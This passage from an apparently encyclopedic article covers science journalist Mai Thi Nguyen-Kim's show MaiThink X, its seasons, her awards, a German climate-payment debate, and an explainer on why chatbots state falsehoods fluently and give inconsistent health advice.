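The government of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats had promised in 2021 to develop such a payment. One obstacle was that the state had a tax number for every resident but no matching list of bank accounts. The other was that it had already committed the money to other uses, including subsidies for better heating and insulation and the abolition of a surcharge on electricity bills. The coalition collapsed in November 2024 without having paid anything.

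A good objection to the payment is that some poorer people would lose out, even though it helps them on average. A pensioner with an old oil boiler in a badly insulated village house may emit far more than a well-paid tenant in a new city flat, and would gain much more from a new heating system than from 155 euros a year. Supporters reply that the state can pay everybody and help such cases separately, which is true but requires additional money. The summary's claim that low-income households "hardly cause any greenhouse gases" is too strong. They emit clearly less than rich households, but they still heat their homes, and many drive.

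On the same day, ZDF published a 22-minute conversation with climate economist Matthias Kalkuhl about why the world is not bringing climate change under control. The economic case for climate money is strong. Whether to spend the income on payments or on insulation is a political choice, and the next government chose to provide relief through lower electricity costs instead.

### Eleven seasons

The first season had six episodes. According to the epguides.tv episode guide *MaiThink X*, it began with freedom of speech and also covered the clock change, artificial intelligence, abortion, organic food and obesity. The second season followed in March and April 2022. Its topics included genetic tests, the box that measures television ratings, and the genetic engineering of crops, a subject on which Nguyen-Kim regularly gets angry messages. The Aachen Engineering Award mentions the outrage after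 she published a pointed article on the technology's opportunities. She said that on such days she longs for the laboratory.

Several of the show's subjects came from her 2021 book. She covered animal experiments again in the episode "Which lives do we save?", and the eighth season opened on 2 March 2025 with an episode on dark stories about the pharmaceutical industry.

Nguyen-Kim's parental leave interrupted the show's usual schedule in 2023. It returned on 17 September with six special episodes. The first was about whether punishment is necessary, and the second was titled "We are all conspiracy theorists". After that the show ran two seasons a year, in spring and autumn, and by 2025 it had fourteen new episodes annually.

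The eleventh season began on 11 October 2026. Viply's *MAITHINK X* (2026), a preview on a celebrity news site, gives the schedule as seven Sundays at 22.15, with each episode available online from six in the morning:

- whether people can sleep too much
- the menopause
- the benefits of psychotherapy
- narcissism
- gut bacteria, fibre and probiotics
- *Heilpraktiker*, alternative practitioners whom German law lets treat patients without a medical degree
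- the reliability of AI

Six of the seven are about health or psychology, whereas the early seasons had more politics. Questions about sleep and the gut are closer to viewers' daily lives, and bad advice online is most common on these topics. Nguyen-Kim told Viply that the team wants to sort information and give context as well as explain science.

### Terra X documentaries

Her Terra X documentaries are calmer and stay closer to her training. An early series, *Wunderwelt Chemie* ("The wonderful world of chemistry"), was about the building blocks of matter and life. In September 2025 she presented *Chemie des Kochens* ("The chemistry of cooking"), a two-part documentary with Käßbohrer again as executive producer. ZDF's interview about it is titled "My kitchen is also my laboratory".

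One subject of MAITHINK X is the Maillard reaction, in which sugars and the building blocks of proteins combine when heated to form brown, strong-smelling compounds. The reaction is fast only well above the boiling point of water. The surface of a wet steak stays at about 100 degrees until the water has evaporated, so a cook who wants a brown crust should dry the meat first.

### The later awards

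Nguyen-Kim received the Aachen Engineering Award on 3 September 2022 in the coronation hall of Aachen's city hall. The city jointly awards the prize with RWTH Aachen University, where she had worked on her doctorate. A journalist was an unusual choice for the prize, whose earlier winners include the astronaut Thomas Reiter and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9. The university's rector, Ulrich Rüdiger, said that Nguyen-Kim had built a bridge between science, politicians and the public, and called her a role model for the students. She argued that engineers' work is for nothing if people don't understand it.

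A month later, on 5 October, she accepted the Lorenz Oken Medal in Hanover from the GDNÄ, the Society of German Naturalists and Physicians. Oken founded the society in 1822 to connect researchers with one another and with the public. The GDNÄ honoured her for reaching people who otherwise have little access to science, especially young people, and for helping the public form its opinions. She gave an acceptance speech on the importance of social media.

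MAITHINK X won a Grimme-Preis in the entertainment category in 2026 for its two 2025 seasons. It had been nominated in the same category in 2022. The 2026 prize went to Nguyen-Kim, Käßbohrer and Adick, with Adick receiving it on behalf of the writers. The Grimme-Institut had also given Nguyen-Kim a personal award in 2021, in the information and culture category.

The jury objected that people often use the word *Wissenschaftsskepsis*, "scepticism about science", to play down ignorance of how science works or the rejection of findings that do not suit them. It called the show the ideal antidote and praised its clear graphics, its scripts, which are full of punchlines without becoming unserious, and above all its tone. Unlike many comedy news programmes, the jury wrote, the show does not look down on people who believe in quackery, and it does not overlook the problems of science itself.

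The jury thought that this would make science more acceptable to a sceptical audience. That is plausible, but the jury had no data on whether sceptics watch the show or change their minds. It had better evidence that the programme works as entertainment. Lukas Respondek of the nominating committee wrote that Nguyen-Kim seemed far more comfortable as a show host than four years earlier. The juror Steffen Grimberg reported that she still had something uncool about her, as if she were at a science slam, and meant it as a compliment.

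## How she came to cover artificial intelligence

Nguyen-Kim first devoted an episode of MAITHINK X to artificial intelligence on 14 November 2021, just over a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The episode, "Künstliche Intelligenz (KI)", was the fourth of the first season and aired on ZDF's second channel. Her best-documented work on AI dates from autumn 2026, when the subject had become much more relevant to her own job.

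### AI and the flood of information

On 28 September 2026, Viply reported that Nguyen-Kim had said AI-made content makes the flood of information even harder to navigate. She wants MAITHINK X to help people find their way through it. She also answers viewers' questions on the show's Instagram and TikTok channels.

Her worry is reasonable because one person with a language model can produce a hundred versions of a false claim in an afternoon, far faster than her team can check them. The team can't answer every claim on the show, but it can cover the most common ones and teach viewers how to judge the rest.

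Chatbots may also help viewers who cannot follow the studies she cites. They can translate a paper and explain its terms, though viewers still have to trust the explanation or compare it with the original.

### "So (un)verlässlich ist KI"

ZDFneo scheduled "So (un)verlässlich ist KI" ("How (un)reliable AI is") for 22 November 2026 as the last episode of the eleventh season. Viply's preview described it as an episode about the strengths and limits of chatbots and how to use them properly. It very probably aired as planned, since it was still on the channel's schedule a week earlier, according to *Programmänderung ZDFneo PW 47/2026* (2026), a notice of changed broadcasting times.

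The announced subject is reliability, and her September remark was about how much AI-made material there is. Neither shows what she thinks about regulating AI or about the risk of people losing control of it.

A chatbot can state falsehoods in perfect German because a language model learns grammar and facts in the same way. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When someone asks a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece is, picks one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Every sentence in the training text provides an example of grammar, so the model rarely makes grammatical mistakes. But a particular fact may appear only once or twice, or in contradictory versions.

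Sources disagree on whether Nguyen-Kim received her doctorate in 2016 or 2017, so asking a model for the year would be a good test. A model trained on all of these sources could give either year and sound equally certain.

Later training can encourage guessing. Suppose developers give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If the model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, so saying "I don't know" scores better. Many chatbots can now also search the web, which helps with things like dates, but they can still choose a poor source or misread a good one.

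How much this matters depends on the question. Health is a useful example because many people now ask chatbots about their symptoms. Two German tests from 2026 reached rather different conclusions. Stiftung Warentest, the country's best-known consumer testing organisation, found ChatGPT convincing at checking symptoms, according to MOZ's *Diagnose mit KI*, a newspaper report from July. Marvin Kopka, a psychologist and medical informatics researcher, examined several versions of ChatGPT for accuracy and consistency. In AOK's *Studie* (2026), an interview the health insurer published in October, he warned of shortcomings in the answers.

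Both can be right, because a chatbot that usually gives good advice may still give different advice when someone asks again. Suppose each answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether to see a doctor today, has an independent 80% chance of being correct. Two answers would then contradict each other 32% of the time. In practice, a chatbot's mistakes are often not independent, and it may repeat the same wrong answer every time. Asking twice can expose an unreliable answer, but two matching answers don't prove the advice is correct.
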